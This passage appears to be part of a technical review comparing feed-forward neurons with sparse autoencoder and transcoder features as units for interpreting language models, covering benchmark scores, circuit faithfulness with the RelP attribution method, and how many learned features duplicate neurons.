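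Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the study of language models in 2023, and learned features soon largely replaced neurons as the standard unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of work Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published in 2024, applies SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. It compares 100 random SAE features with 100 random feed-forward neurons and reports that the features' activations were significantly easier to interpret and more specific. In a smaller sample read by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

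### Neurons on a benchmark for learned features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), Ye, Inaba and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds. They evaluated the feed-forward neurons of five language models with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten neurons with the largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

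The table gives two of the scores for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the description score, GPT-4o writes a description of a feature and then predicts which of 14 texts activate it. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few selected features.

| Units | Description, Gemma | Description, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
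| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The last row makes it harder to conclude that neurons nearly match the SAE. In Gemma, the description score for ordinary neurons is only 30 percent of the way from the untrained model's score to the SAE's. In Llama, it is 59 percent of the way. Keeping only the ten most active neurons raises this to 90 percent or more but lowers the probing score below the untrained model's. In Gemma, neither version of the neurons comes close to the SAE on both tests.

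Only two of the 14 texts used for the description scores activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.86, more than any method in the table. The reported margins of two standard errors are about ±0.25 for these scores, so the data are consistent with no difference between SAEs and neurons, but also with a sizeable one.

Other tests showed clearer differences. Neurons did better on absorption, a problem in which a general feature, such as one for words that begin with "S", fails to activate on some of those words because a more specific feature activates instead. The absorption score was about 0.09 for the SAEs and zero for neurons. The SAEs were better at separating correlated properties, such as gender and profession, scoring 0.17 in Gemma and 0.22 in Llama, compared with less than 0.05 for neurons. Ye and colleagues warn that this score changes a lot with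 the number of features removed.

One of the researchers also read the top ten texts for 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The comparison included features from a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but is trained to compute a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
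| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

SAE features and neurons did about equally badly. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every neuron, whereas this reader found none for 72 percent. The two studies differed in both their models and their instructions. Geva and colleagues accepted a pattern shared by only a few prefixes, while Ye and colleagues allowed the answer "uninterpretable".

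### Neurons as parts of a circuit

Arora and colleagues instead compared the units by how many are needed to reproduce a model's behaviour. A small set of units that does this for a particular task is called a *circuit*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on subject-verb agreement, the task Lakretz and colleagues had used, with sentence beginnings like "The secretaries near the cars".

They gave every unit an attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the units with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured *m*, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

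(*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing)

If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit at its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, *completeness*, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit disabled. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the model has another way to solve the task.

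How well neurons did depended largely on two choices, one of which was what to count as a neuron. Earlier circuit studies had used the dimensions of a feed-forward layer's output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness, as expected if only the hidden units have a privileged basis.

The other choice was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had adapted, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when computing gradients. For example, it treats the factor 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ) in the Swish function as a constant. A unit's score is its change in activation between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the gradient of *m*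 in this simplified model.

Gated layers need a correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its own gradient gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradients so that the scores add up to the output. It also needs one gradient calculation per example, whereas integrated gradients used ten.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed. Hidden units also came close to SAE features in two Gemma models. The comparison may even have favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error, which is everything the SAE failed to capture, as a single unit.

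Even when a circuit is small, people may not be able to understand its neurons. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The other 234 evidently had less meaningful labels. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

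Still, changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Scaling the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

### What learned features add

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In late layers of four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of all features but 58 to 83 percent of feature activations, because they are active much more often than the others.

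Ye and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, that only 3 percent of a transcoder's features match a neuron. But they counted a match only if the similarity was above 0.9, and they counted each feature once, however often it was active. They also looked at a middle layer, and features that match a neuron become common only from about the middle of a model onwards.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that retraining the transcoder from a different random start reproduces only neuron features, but their counts show that other features reappear too. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were neuron features. With a million features, 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared were neuron features, so about half of the stable features did not correspond to a neuron.

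The researchers replaced a layer with either a transcoder or the layer's own most active neurons to see how much of the layer's computation each kind of unit captures. The neurons did badly at first, but after the researchers trained a linear correction for the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original with neurons than with transcoders. The transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to make little difference to the predictions. This result depends on the correction trained for the neurons.

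The clearest advantage of learned features is for specific, rare patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, which a classifier could detect from neurons with a mean score of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that most activated the unit selected for each phrase contained that phrase for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron's activation can therefore help predict a phrase even when the neuron is not a detector for it. The figure for neurons rose to 20.1 percent in a Gemma 4 model that has far more of them because it divides its feed-forward layers among many "experts".

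Learned features also keep a consistent meaning over a wider range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features when they used only top-activating examples, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole activation range. A typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches, so much of what the transcoder does in these cases may be to discard the neuron's weaker activations.
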